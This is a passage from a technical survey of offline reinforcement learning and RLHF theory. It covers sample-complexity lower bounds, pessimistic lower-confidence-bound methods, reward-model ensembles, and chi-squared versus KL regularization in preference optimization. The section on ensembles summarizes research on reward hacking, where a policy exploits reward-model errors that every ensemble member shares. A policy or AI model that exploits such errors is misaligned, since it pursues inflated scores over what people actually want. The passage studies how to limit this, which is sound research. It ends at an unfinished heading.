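Even infinite data may be insufficient in such endless problems, as Amortila, Jiang and Xie (2020) show with a two-state example in *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting*. Suppose state A gives no reward and leads to B, where the agent stays. With the same weighting of 0.9, A's value is 0.9 times B's, and a single feature equal to 0.9 for A and 1 for B represents this exactly. But observations of A confirm only this ratio, which holds whatever reward B gives. Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett (2021), in *Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, show that with somewhat better feature coverage, the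 amount of data required falls from infinite to exponential in d.

### Data that include unreachable states

In Zanette's problems, no dataset has a finite all-policy concentrability coefficient, so poor coverage could still explain the failure. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, shows that learning can be hard even with good coverage. It constructs problems with S states in which the coefficient is at most 16 and the function class contains every policy's value function, yet any algorithm needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples to find a good policy.

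The agent makes one decision that matters. A safe action leads to a reward of 3/8. A risky action leads to one of many intermediate states, chosen at random from a hidden subset that the paper calls *planted*. No policy can reach the other, unplanted states. The problem comes in two versions. (The figures below leave out the paper's discounting of later rewards.)

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
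| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X, which pays 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of the risky action | 1/4 | 1/2 |

All other transitions from intermediate states lead to Y, where the reward is 0. The safe action is best in version 1 and the risky one in version 2.

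The data sample planted and unplanted intermediate states uniformly. In both versions, one-eighth of these samples lead to X, three-eighths to Z and half to Y, so the overall frequencies don't distinguish the versions. The versions have the same rewards at X and Y but different rewards at Z, which the data omit. This omission doesn't violate concentrability, because no policy reaches Z.

A learner could tell the versions apart by finding out which states are planted and watching where they lead, but this requires seeing the same intermediate state more than once. With a million intermediate states and 1,000 observations of them, the chance that none appears twice is still 61 percent. Without a repeat, the data look almost the same in both versions.

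If the dataset contained no unplanted states, about 100 observations of planted states would be enough to distinguish a probability of 1/4 from 1/2 with less than 1 percent error. The unplanted states therefore make learning harder, and the learner can't discard them because it doesn't know which they are. This is *over-coverage*, in which the data include states that no policy visits.

The function class doesn't help identify the planted states either. It contains two functions, one per version, and each gives all intermediate states the same value. The class isn't Bellman complete, because backing up version 1's values under version 2's transitions gives 1/2 for planted states and 1/6 for unplanted ones. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible planted subset. With 100 intermediate states, 25 of them planted, there are about 2.4 × 10²³ such subsets.

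S^(1/3) is modest for ordinary S. For a million states it is 100, and the constant in the proof reduces the guarantee to about five samples. But function approximation usually aims for a sample requirement that doesn't depend on the number of states, and here the requirement grows without limit as S increases. With 10³⁰ states, the proof requires about 500 million samples. An online learner could try the risky action repeatedly and average the results, and the number of trials it needs wouldn't depend on S.

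Real datasets usually come from running a policy, which can't visit unreachable states. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore prove a second bound for data generated by a mixture of policies. They stack several layers of planted states, so the informative reward is reachable but extremely rare. The number of samples must then grow polynomially with the number of states, or exponentially with the concentrability coefficient or the effective length of the episode.

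### When the data cover only the best policy

Bellman completeness rules out both constructions above, and together with all-policy coverage it makes learning possible with a polynomial amount of data. But all-policy coverage is rare in practice. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that completeness is not enough in general when the data cover only the best policy.

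In their construction the agent first chooses u or v. One of these pays 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in group A. The other pays 1 with the slightly higher probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in group B. The two groups are large, equal in size and unlabeled. From any state in a group the agent moves to that group's final state, where it chooses x, y or z:

| Final state | Action z | The better of x and y | The worse of x and y |
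|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Group B | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The problems fall into four families, one for each combination of two unknowns: whether u or v leads to group A, and whether x or y is the better action. Each family includes every way to divide the middle states into two equal groups.

The best policy goes to group B and picks z, for a return of 3/2 + Δ. The data contain u and v equally often, and always z at the end, so the best policy's coefficient is at most 2. Since x and y never appear in the data, the learner could only choose between them at random in group A, which would earn −1/2 on average, so it should stick with z. It then needs to know whether u or v leads to group B, because going to group A and picking z earns only 1/2. Guessing gives an expected regret of about 1/2.

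The learner can find out in two ways. It can compare the immediate rewards of u and v, which takes about 1/Δ² observations. Or it can look for a middle state that u or v leads to in one record and that leads to a known final state in another, which takes about √S observations. To bring regret below ε, the learner therefore needs about min(√S, 1/Δ²)/ε samples. With a million states and Δ = 0.01, the minimum is 1,000. In this simple version, the learner could see the link directly in records of whole episodes, but Liu and colleagues extend the construction so that a similar bound holds for such records too, with an additional limit that grows exponentially with H.

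In a bandit, failing to distinguish two actions whose rewards differ by Δ adds at most Δ to regret. Here the values of u and v under the best play also differ by only Δ, but choosing wrongly leads to regret of more than 1. Group A's high value depends on choosing correctly between x and y afterward, and the learner has no data for that choice. It can therefore estimate the value of each first action almost exactly and still lack the information needed to achieve that value.

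Liu and colleagues also collect earlier results about which assumptions are sufficient:

| Values that the function class contains | Bellman completeness | Coverage | Is polynomial data enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy's | Not assumed | All policies | No |
| Best policy's | Assumed | All policies | Yes |
| Best policy's | Assumed | Best policy only | No |
| Best policy's, linear class | Assumed | Best policy only | Yes |
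| Every policy's | Assumed | Best policy only | Yes |

#### Estimation and decision

The paper's explanation is that a learner must both estimate values and make a decision that is safe given the uncertainty that remains. Suppose the data have narrowed Q* down to a set of candidate functions. Let M stand for any environment whose best values are in that set, π_M for its best policy, and M* for the true environment. The learner picks a distribution ρ over policies. For any weight λ > 0, the best choice of ρ gives

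regret ≤ min_ρ max_M { J_M(π_M) − E_{π∼ρ}[J_M(π)] − λ·err(M) } + λ·err(M*)

Here err(M) measures how badly the candidates can violate M's Bellman equation on the states and actions that π_M visits. The min–max term is the *decision complexity*, and λ·err(M*) is what *estimation error* contributes. The inequality holds because the maximum includes M*, so the regret in M* minus λ·err(M*) can't exceed the min–max term.

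A learner's loss depends on which actions are available as well as on its uncertainty about their values. Suppose the learner has narrowed the possibilities to two. In one, action x is worth 1 and action y is worth 0, and in the other these values are swapped. The learner can do no better than flip a coin, which loses 1/2 on average in either case. Now add an action z worth 0.99 in both cases. The uncertainty about x and y is the same, but the learner can choose z and lose only 0.01.

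In the four-family problem, Bellman completeness keeps the estimation error small, and the difficulty is in the decision. Liu and colleagues show that the decision complexity is manageable if the best action in every state is better than the others by a clear margin, or if the objective includes a suitable penalty, such as the KL penalty. With a KL penalty, they obtain a regret bound proportional to √(C*/n), where both policies' returns include the penalty. The constant in this bound grows roughly as β² at high optimization pressure, so the guarantee weakens as the penalty is reduced.

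### Which uses of learned rewards face these barriers?

With one decision per episode, there is no next state, so the learner needs no backup and each label is a noisy measurement of the quantity it is fitting. Wang and colleagues note that ordinary least squares is then accurate under the same two assumptions, linear realizability and good feature coverage. Suppose d = 10, the label noise has standard deviation 1, and the data cover the features evenly. With 100,000 labels, the predicted reward of any response has a standard error of at most about 0.01, even if that response never appeared in the data. Over 20 steps, learning under the same assumptions could require trillions of samples.

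RLHF on single responses is a one-step problem of this kind. We can also treat each token as a decision, but then we know the transition rule exactly, since the next state is the existing text plus the new token. The developer can generate complete responses from any policy and score them with R̂, without inferring transitions from a dataset. PPO trains an estimate of long-run value, but on responses that the current policy has just produced. Errors in the reward model can still make optimization fail in such systems, but the barriers described here don't apply.

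These problems don't always arise when agents are trained on learned rewards for many-step tasks, either. The Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained against frozen reward models played the games live, so they could observe the consequences of their actions even though their reward models were out of date.

The barriers apply when a developer has to use fixed records to learn both what people want and what effects actions have. The hospital described earlier would face them if it also had to learn its reward from physicians' ratings. A company might optimize an assistant for the quality of whole conversations, using only logged ones. The user's next message is then part of the transition, and the logs don't show how users would have replied to a different answer. The same problem arises for an agent that operates software if the developer trains it only on recordings of past sessions.

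In models that score unfinished work, such as the first half of a proof, the risk of errors multiplying depends on the training method. If the developer has the current policy finish each attempt many times and fits the model to the results, every label measures the long-run value directly. Wang and colleagues observe that a polynomial number of samples is enough when regression targets come from such fresh rollouts. If the developer instead uses another policy's records to fit each step's score to the next step's estimated score, errors can multiply.

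A better reward model removes only some of these difficulties. In the 20-level problem above, the transitions are the same in both versions, so a reward model that was exact on the special states would be enough to solve it. But Wang and colleagues also give a variant in which the rewards are deterministic and the amplified errors are in the estimated transitions. In the problem with planted states, every reward a policy can earn is the same in both versions, so even with a reward model that was exact on every reachable state, the learner would not know whether to take the risky action.

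## Does distrusting poorly covered actions help?

Pessimism means scoring each action by a lower confidence bound on its reward instead of by the estimate. An action with few observations is then chosen only if its average reward is far above the others'. If the bounds are valid, regret depends on how well the data cover one good policy, and gaps elsewhere do little harm. But pessimism loses reward when the best actions are rare in the data, and valid bounds are hard to compute for a neural network.

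### The lower-confidence-bound rule

For a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a penalty b(a) from each action's observed average r̂(a) and choose the action with the highest result:

score(a) = r̂(a) − b(a)

b(a) = √( log(2|A|/δ) / (2N(a)) )

Here N(a) is the number of observations of action a, |A| is the number of actions, and δ is the failure probability the developer accepts. An action with no observations gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.

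With 100 actions and δ = 0.001, the penalty is about 2.47/√N(a). Four of the actions might look like this:

| Action | Observations | Average | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| B | 400 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| C | 1 | 1.00 | 2.47 | −1.47 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

A greedy rule would choose C, while the pessimistic rule chooses B. C would need 19 observations, all with a reward of 1, to beat B. Rewards are never negative, so a score below 0 gives no information about an action. The order of C and D therefore reflects only the formula, and it matters only if every action scores below 0. On the earlier bandit with 125 million actions, where the greedy rule almost always failed, the best action scores about 0.5 and all the others score below 0.

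### Why one well-covered policy is enough

By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that a given action's average is off by more than b(a) is at most δ/|A|. With |A| actions, the probability that any average is off by more than its penalty is at most δ. Otherwise, every score lies between r(a) − 2b(a) and r(a), where r(a) is the action's true reward. If the rule chooses action â, then for any comparison action a,

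r(â) ≥ score(â) ≥ score(a) ≥ r(a) − 2b(a)

The rule therefore loses at most 2b(a) relative to a. The penalty of the chosen action doesn't appear in this bound, because that action's score is already no higher than its true reward. For the greedy rule, the same reasoning gives a loss of up to b(a) + b(â), and b(â) can be large. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao and colleagues call the pessimistic inequality a folklore result and note that it holds whatever the structure of the problem.

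In the table, the chosen action's true reward is at most 0.165 below A's, however few observations the other actions have. This limit depends on the number of actions only through a logarithm, so having a million actions instead of 100 would raise it to 0.22.

To express the bound in terms of coverage, suppose the best action makes up at least 1/C* of the data. Once N is at least 8C*·log(1/δ), the dataset very probably contains at least N/(2C*) observations of it, so with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

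regret ≤ 2√( C* · log(2|A|/δ) / N )

With C* = 10, 100 actions, δ = 0.001 and 100,000 observations, this is 0.07.

The comparison action doesn't have to be the best one, so the rule does nearly as well as any common action even if the best action never appears in the data. Huang and colleagues point out that, for language models, a method with a single-policy guarantee never ends up much worse than the reference policy. Strong greedy optimization did end up much worse in the earlier model with rare bad outputs.

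The size of the penalty matters. If we doubled the penalties in the table, A would score 0.34 and B 0.30, so the rule would choose A. Larger penalties bring the rule closer to choosing the most frequent action, and smaller ones bring it closer to the greedy rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that in a bandit no single penalty size is optimal for every dataset. When the best action makes up more than half of the data, choosing the most frequent action fails with a probability that falls exponentially in N. To match that rate, the penalties would have to be so large that the rule would do badly on datasets where the best action is less common.

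This conflict disappears with two or more prompts. The pessimistic rule then matches the earlier lower bound for several prompts, up to logarithmic factors, for every value of C*, and it does not require C* as an input.

In problems with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract a penalty at every Bellman backup. For most values of C*, this needs at most 1/(1 − γ)² times as much data as their lower bound, where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. For γ = 0.9, the factor is 100. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, also make the backup more conservative. They show that in certain settings this finds approximately the best policy within the states and actions that the data cover, without assuming concentrability in advance.

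### Pessimism with comparison data

Zhu and colleagues extend the idea to rewards learned from comparisons. Their *pessimistic maximum likelihood* method starts with the usual estimate θ̂ of the reward's weights and then forms a confidence set, which contains every weight vector θ that satisfies

‖θ − θ̂‖_{Σ_D + λI} ≤ f

The small number λ makes the matrix invertible. The radius f is essentially the earlier bound on the estimate's error, so the set contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ. The method scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any θ in the set gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest score:

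max_π min_θ E_π[ θ·(φ(x, y) − v) ]

The fixed vector v is a reference point, which the method needs because comparisons reveal only differences between responses. If φ_π is the policy's average feature vector, the inner minimum has a formula:

score(π) = θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f · √( (φ_π − v)ᵀ (Σ_D + λI)⁻¹ (φ_π − v) )

The first term is the estimated reward. The second is a penalty that is large when the policy's features differ from v in a direction that few comparisons tested.

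In the four-action problem on which the greedy policy failed, only one comparison provided information about the first weight. Suppose v is the feature vector of a₃, so that a₃ scores 0. If the confidence set contains the true weights, a₁ can't score above its true reward of −0.9, even though its estimated reward was 1.46. Many comparisons provided information about the second weight, so the score of the best action, a₄, approaches its true value of 0.1 as n grows. The method therefore chooses a₃ at first, with a regret of 0.1, and a₄ once there are enough comparisons.

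The choice of v can greatly change the penalty. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Because the first feature is the same in both, comparing them provides no information about its weight, but that weight also has no effect on which response is better. With v = 0, the penalty for this irrelevant uncertainty grows without limit as λ approaches 0, while setting v = (1, 0) removes it. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

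Because the penalty depends on average features, some uncertainty can cancel within a policy, as in the earlier example with features (1, 1) and (1, −1).

Leaving out λ, the resulting guarantee is

regret ≤ C · Λ · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

where Λ is the square root in the penalty, evaluated for the best policy. It measures how well the comparisons cover that policy's features, and no other policy's coverage matters. If Λ is ten times as large, the same guarantee takes 100 times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for large enough n, every algorithm has a regret of order Λ√(d/n) on some problem, so nothing can do much better in the worst case.

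### When pessimism gives up reward

These results assume that the data cover a good policy. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao and colleagues drop this assumption, fixing the number of observations N(a) of each action a and allowing any action to be the best. They study rules that add α/√N(a) to each action's average observed reward, where α is negative for a pessimistic rule, zero for a greedy one and positive for an optimistic one. For every α within a certain range on either side of zero, the worst-case regret is optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors.

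Suppose rewards are 0 or 1. Action A has 10,000 observations and gives 1 half the time, while action B has one observation. A pessimistic rule always chooses A, so it loses 0.5 on average if B always gives 1. An optimistic rule always chooses B, so it loses 0.5 on average if B always gives 0. The greedy rule chooses B if its one observation was 1, and A otherwise. Its expected regret is at most about 0.06, which occurs when B gives 1 with probability 1/4 or 3/4.

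The theorem is compatible with the guarantee of Rashidinejad and colleagues because their class of problems excludes those where the best action is poorly covered. But the theorem shows that the case for pessimism depends on which problems a developer expects.

Bounds for particular problems make the difference clearer. With k actions numbered from best to worst, n_i observations of action i, and Δ_i for its gap to the best action, Xiao and colleagues prove

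pessimistic: regret ≤ min_i [ Δ_i + √((8/n_i)·log(k/δ)) ] + δ

optimistic: regret ≤ min_i [ Δ_i + max_{j>i} √((8/n_j)·log(k/δ)) ] + δ

To do well, pessimism needs many observations of one good action, while optimism needs many observations of every action worse than some good one. Optimism's condition would hold if a hospital had tried all the poor treatments thoroughly and the good ones hardly at all. Suppose there are ten actions, and a random five have unlimited data while the others have one observation each. The regret bound for pessimism is then lower than the one for optimism for at least 251 of the 252 possible sets of five, and the only possible exception is the five worst actions. In simulations with random sets of well-observed actions, the share of problems on which pessimism did best approached 1 as the number of actions grew.

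Pessimism suits language models for a similar reason. The data cover the reference policy's usual answers by construction, and no dataset covers every bad answer. However, a pessimistic method may never produce a rare answer that people would have liked much more.

Xiao and colleagues also show that every rule has far higher regret than some other rule on at least one problem. To compare rules, they propose judging regret relative to how hard it is to estimate the best action's value. By this criterion, the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily bad. The criterion favors pessimism because it gives less weight to high regret on problems where the data contain little information about the best action.

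For problems with many steps, the other paper by Xiao and colleagues, *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, likewise expects no major worst-case advantage for pessimism. It also criticizes the experimental evidence, because almost all the promising benchmark results use data from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. Such data favors pessimistic algorithms, and the paper calls collecting it this way unrealistic. The criticism is weaker for a language model whose reference policy already gives good answers to most prompts.

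### Preferences that no reward explains

Pessimistic maximum likelihood also assumes that the labels reflect a reward. But preferences can be circular, with most people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function produces this pattern under the Bradley–Terry model. A common aim is then to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to guarantee finding such a policy.

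A small example illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the dataset compares only responses a and b, and each wins half the time. A third response, c, never appears, and there are three possibilities for how it would do:

| Version | c against a | c against b | Unbeaten responses in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c always wins | Even | b |
| 2 | Even | c always wins | a |
| 3 | c always loses | c always loses | a and b |

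In each version, an unbeaten response makes up half of the data, so its concentrability coefficient is 2. But every policy gives at least one of the three responses a probability of at least 1/3. If that response is a, c beats the policy at least two-thirds of the time in version 1. If it is b, the same happens in version 2. If it is c, a beats the policy at least two-thirds of the time in version 3. More comparisons of a with b would not help. If the preferences came from a reward function, the even result would show that a and b are equally good, and if the data covered a best response, both would be best.

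Huang and colleagues respond with an iterative method in which the policy competes against itself. Its guarantee requires a "local coverage" condition, which is stronger than single-policy coverage but much weaker than all-policy coverage.

### Approximating the bounds for neural networks

With linear rewards, the lowest reward in the confidence set has a formula. For a neural network, the set contains every setting of the weights that fits the comparisons about equally well. Finding the lowest reward in that set would be a large optimization problem, and training would have to solve it again whenever the policy changed. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly implementable for neural networks, and they point to heuristic alternatives, including a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

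Huang and colleagues consider measuring uncertainty perhaps the greatest barrier to pessimism in language models. In several earlier papers, researchers tried to avoid measuring it by adding a term to the DPO objective that rewards imitating the reference policy's responses. The guarantees for this method require the set of possible policies to be convex. Language models don't meet this condition, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantees can fail without it. Their own method uses a stronger penalty, based on the χ² divergence, as an implicit form of pessimism.

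Another approach is to train several reward models, called an *ensemble*, and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two ways to combine their scores. *Worst-case optimization* uses the lowest score, and *uncertainty-weighted optimization* uses the average minus λ times the variance.

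Suppose five reward models score one answer at 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and all of them score another answer at 0.35. The first answer has the higher average, 0.40, but only because of the 0.9, which may be an overestimate. Scoring each answer by its lowest score gives the first answer 0.2, and scoring by the average minus the variance gives it 0.33. The second answer gets 0.35 under both methods, so both rank it higher. The paper notes that worst-case optimization, which uses the lowest score, can be so conservative that performance suffers.

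Some methods need only one reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) mentions Bayesian dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and measures how much its prediction varies. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for a reward model that predicts a whole distribution of rewards for each response. One way to turn the distribution into a score is to imagine an adversary who shifts it toward lower rewards, with a penalty of τ per unit of KL divergence. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the score under the adversary's best shift is μ − σ²/(2τ), which has the same form as uncertainty-weighted optimization.

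The reward model in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) also predicts reward distributions, and training subtracts λ times an uncertainty estimate from the reward. The method estimates uncertainty by comparing each response's reward distribution with those of recent responses from training. This may miss gradual drift, because the recent responses move away from the labeled data along with the policy.

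None of these estimates has the guarantee that Hoeffding's inequality gives for a bandit. The proof of the pessimistic bound requires the true reward of the chosen action to be at least as high as its score. Measuring disagreement between models doesn't guarantee this, because models trained on the same comparisons can make the same mistake. In the earlier example where approval rose steadily up to 500 words, several linear reward models trained on enough labels would all give a 5,000-word answer a very high score, and their scores would be nearly the same.

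### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, summarize the first experiments with reward-model ensembles. Coste and colleagues (2023) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles often reduce overoptimization, especially when their members differ before reward training begins. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that optimization could still exploit errors shared by every member. Earlier, Gleave and Irving (2022) found only a weak relation between an ensemble's estimated uncertainty and its actual error.

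The analysis by Afrin and Shihab explains the limit. Suppose each of J models has an error made up of a shared part c and an independent part u. Then

variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

If the shared and independent parts of each model's error both have a variance of 0.5, the average of five models has an error variance of 0.6, compared with 1 for a single model. With 100 models, it is still 0.505. The shared part is the same in every model, so it doesn't contribute to their disagreement, and a penalty on disagreement cannot reduce it.

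Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If all the models overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were that much better. Detecting the mistake takes outside evidence, such as new human labels or a program that checks answers.

In one test with reward models from several families, four models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the test measured errors against another learned model, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

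A further test used an exact check of the answers. A small language model, SmolLM2-360M, produced 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school math problems, and five reward models scored them. On 120 test problems, Afrin and Shihab compared several ways to combine the scores and pick one answer:

| Method | Problems with a correct choice |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Average of five | 10.0% |
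| Lowest of five | 10.8% |
| Average with an uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |

Both pessimistic methods beat the plain average by one problem, well within the margin of error. Compared with all the single models, averaging five models raised the rate of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 5.8, and the selected answers' scores were less inflated. But no method picked a correct answer for more than 13 of the 120 problems, although about 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32.

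The generator was weak, with only 3 percent of its answers correct, and choosing among 32 answers applies much less optimization pressure than training a policy. Afrin and Shihab also ran a small DPO training experiment, but three runs were too few to show whether using disagreement to choose the training data helps.

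## Does keeping the policy close to its starting model bound regret?

Most developers limit optimization by penalizing distance from the reference policy π_ref. This requires no estimate of the reward model's uncertainty, but how well it works depends on how the penalty measures distance. KL divergence grows so slowly with the density ratio that a policy can make a very rare output common while incurring only a small KL penalty, so limiting KL bounds regret only weakly. Penalizing χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which grows in proportion to the density ratio, gives the same kind of guarantee as pessimism.

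### What a rare output costs

The χ² divergence is the average squared distance of the density ratio from 1:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{π_ref}[(π/π_ref − 1)²] = E_π[π/π_ref] − 1

Expanding the square gives the second form, which is the average density ratio from the earlier coverage bounds, minus 1.

Suppose π_ref produces a certain output once in a million responses. A new policy produces it 10 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like π_ref. The density ratio is then 100,000 for this output and 0.9 for every other one, so

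KL = 0.1 · log(100,000) + 0.9 · log(0.9) ≈ 1.06 nats

χ² ≈ 0.1 · 100,000 + 0.9 · 0.9 − 1 ≈ 10,000

If π_ref produced the output only once in a trillion responses, the KL divergence would be about 2.4 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) and the χ² divergence would be about 10 billion.

Suppose the reward model overrates this output by 1 and scores every other output correctly. The table shows how large the policy's average error can be if we limit either divergence to 1.

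| Probability under π_ref | Root-mean-square error on the data | Largest average error, KL ≤ 1 | Largest average error, χ² ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 0.032 | 0.22 | 0.033 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.095 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000001 | 0.043 | 0.000001 |

With a χ² limit, making the reward model more accurate reduces its error under the policy proportionally, but with a KL limit, making it a thousand times more accurate, from the second row to the third, only about halves the possible error.

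A KL limit does give some guarantee when errors lie between 0 and 1. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which relates averages under two distributions to their KL divergence, implies

E_π[e] ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/E_D[e])

where e is the absolute error and D is the output of π_ref. But for a KL divergence of 1 nat, this bound stays above 0.01 unless the expected error is below about 10^−73.

### Why a χ² penalty works

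In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues show that χ² penalties give guarantees that depend on the coverage of a single comparison policy. The argument is short for a reward model that is already trained. Suppose π̂ maximizes

Ĵ(π) − (1/2β) · χ²(π ‖ π_ref)

where Ĵ is the return under R̂. Let err be the root-mean-square error on the data, and let C_π = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_ref). As before, regret relative to any comparison policy π splits into three differences:

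J(π) − J(π̂) = [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the first bracket is at most err·√C_π. Because π̂ maximizes the penalized objective, the middle bracket is at most the penalty on π minus the penalty on π̂. The last bracket is at most err + err·√χ²(π̂ ‖ π_ref), which could be large, but the subtracted penalty on π̂ grows faster. Their combination never exceeds err + β·err²/2. Therefore

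J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ err·√C_π + (C_π − 1)/(2β) + err + β·err²/2

The coverage of the learned policy π̂ no longer appears in the bound. For C_π = 10 and err = 0.01, β = 300 gives a bound of about 0.07. A smaller β raises the second term because the penalty holds π̂ too close to π_ref, while a larger β raises the last term because π̂ exploits more of the reward model's errors.

The same argument fails with a KL penalty. In the one-in-a-million example, the overestimate contributes 0.1 to the policy's average score, while the KL penalty at β = 20 subtracts only 0.05.

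### Changing one function in direct preference optimization

Huang and colleagues apply this idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the formula π ∝ π_ref·exp(βR̂) in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

R̂(x, y) = (1/β) · log z + a term that depends only on x, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)

Every policy therefore implies a reward difference between any two responses to a prompt. DPO searches for the policy whose implied differences make the labelers' choices most probable.

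*χ²-preference optimization* (χPO) changes the *link function*, which converts a density ratio z into a reward, from log z to z + log z. It also clips very large reward differences. The added z corresponds to a χ² penalty, while log z keeps the usual KL penalty, which prevents any response's probability from falling to zero.

For a density ratio z of 1,000, log z is 6.9 and z + log z is 1,006.9. χPO therefore requires a far larger reward difference for the same increase in probability than the KL penalty does. If rewards range from 0 to R_max, the KL penalty allows density ratios up to about exp(βR_max), while χPO limits them to about 1 + βR_max.

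In the earlier model with rare bad outputs, 99.6 percent of outputs are bad at β = 20 under the KL formula, compared with 8.7 percent under the new link function.

For comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the guarantee for a suitable β is

J(π) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max · e^{2R_max} · √( C_π · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of policies under consideration, n is the number of comparisons, and V_max limits the reward differences that a policy can imply. The policies must include the one that would be optimal under the true reward with both penalties.

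The factor e^{2R_max}, like the constant C in the earlier bound by Zhu and colleagues, grows with the range of rewards, from 7.4 for a range of 1 to about 22,000 for a range of 5. The best β also depends on C_π, which the developer usually doesn't know. Choosing β without knowing C_π still gives a guarantee, but with C_π in place of √C_π.

### Why a lower β or a supervised loss is not enough

A developer could also limit bad outputs by lowering β in the KL formula. At β = 5, bad outputs in the example above reach only 11 percent. But lowering β also gives up reward on responses that the data cover well.

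Huang and colleagues construct a problem with two equally common prompts to show this. For each prompt, π_ref gives response a₀ half the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The developer considers two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, and r₁ is correct.

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt, both functions | ζ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard prompt, r₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
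| Hard prompt, r₂ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With n comparisons, there is about a 37 percent chance that no comparison for the hard prompt includes a₁ or a₂. The two functions then fit the data equally well, and training may select r₂. No method can learn from such data that a₁ is best. But the policy that always answers a₀ is well covered, with C_π = 2, so a method with a single-policy guarantee should do nearly as well as that policy.

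For n = 1,000,000 and ζ = 0.05, the policies trained on r₂ have the following regret compared with always answering a₀:

| Penalty | β | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 5 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.030 |
| KL | 15 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| KL | 30 | 0.009 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| χ² and KL | 1,000 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.00006 |

The easy prompt needs a high β because the reward difference is small, but a high β makes the policy choose a₂ on the hard prompt. Adding the χ² penalty removes this conflict. With suitable values of ζ, the regret of KL-based training can shrink no faster than 1/log n, while χPO's regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

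The earlier method of adding a supervised loss to DPO, so that the policy imitates the reference policy's responses, also fails on this construction. The policies for r₁ and r₂ differ only in that a₁ and a₂ are swapped, and π_ref produces those two equally often. The supervised loss is therefore the same for both policies and can't be used to choose between them.

If the developer could also choose the average of r₁ and r₂, which scores both rare responses at 0.5, minimizing the supervised loss would select it. The resulting policy would almost never give the rare responses at high β. The convexity condition mentioned earlier ensures that such averages are available.

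#### A test on summarization

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of posts to summarize. They started from Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and used GPT-4o to judge summaries against a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
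| 20 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 20 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 20 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 200 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 200 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With the standard settings (β = 20 and one pass), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. DPO deteriorates much faster than χPO with longer training or a larger β, although four passes at β = 20 also hurt χPO. At the same β, χPO also has a stronger total penalty, because it adds a χ² term to the KL term. The experiment therefore supports the claim that χPO is less sensitive to its settings, but not that its best policy is much better than DPO's.

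### Scores with heavy tails

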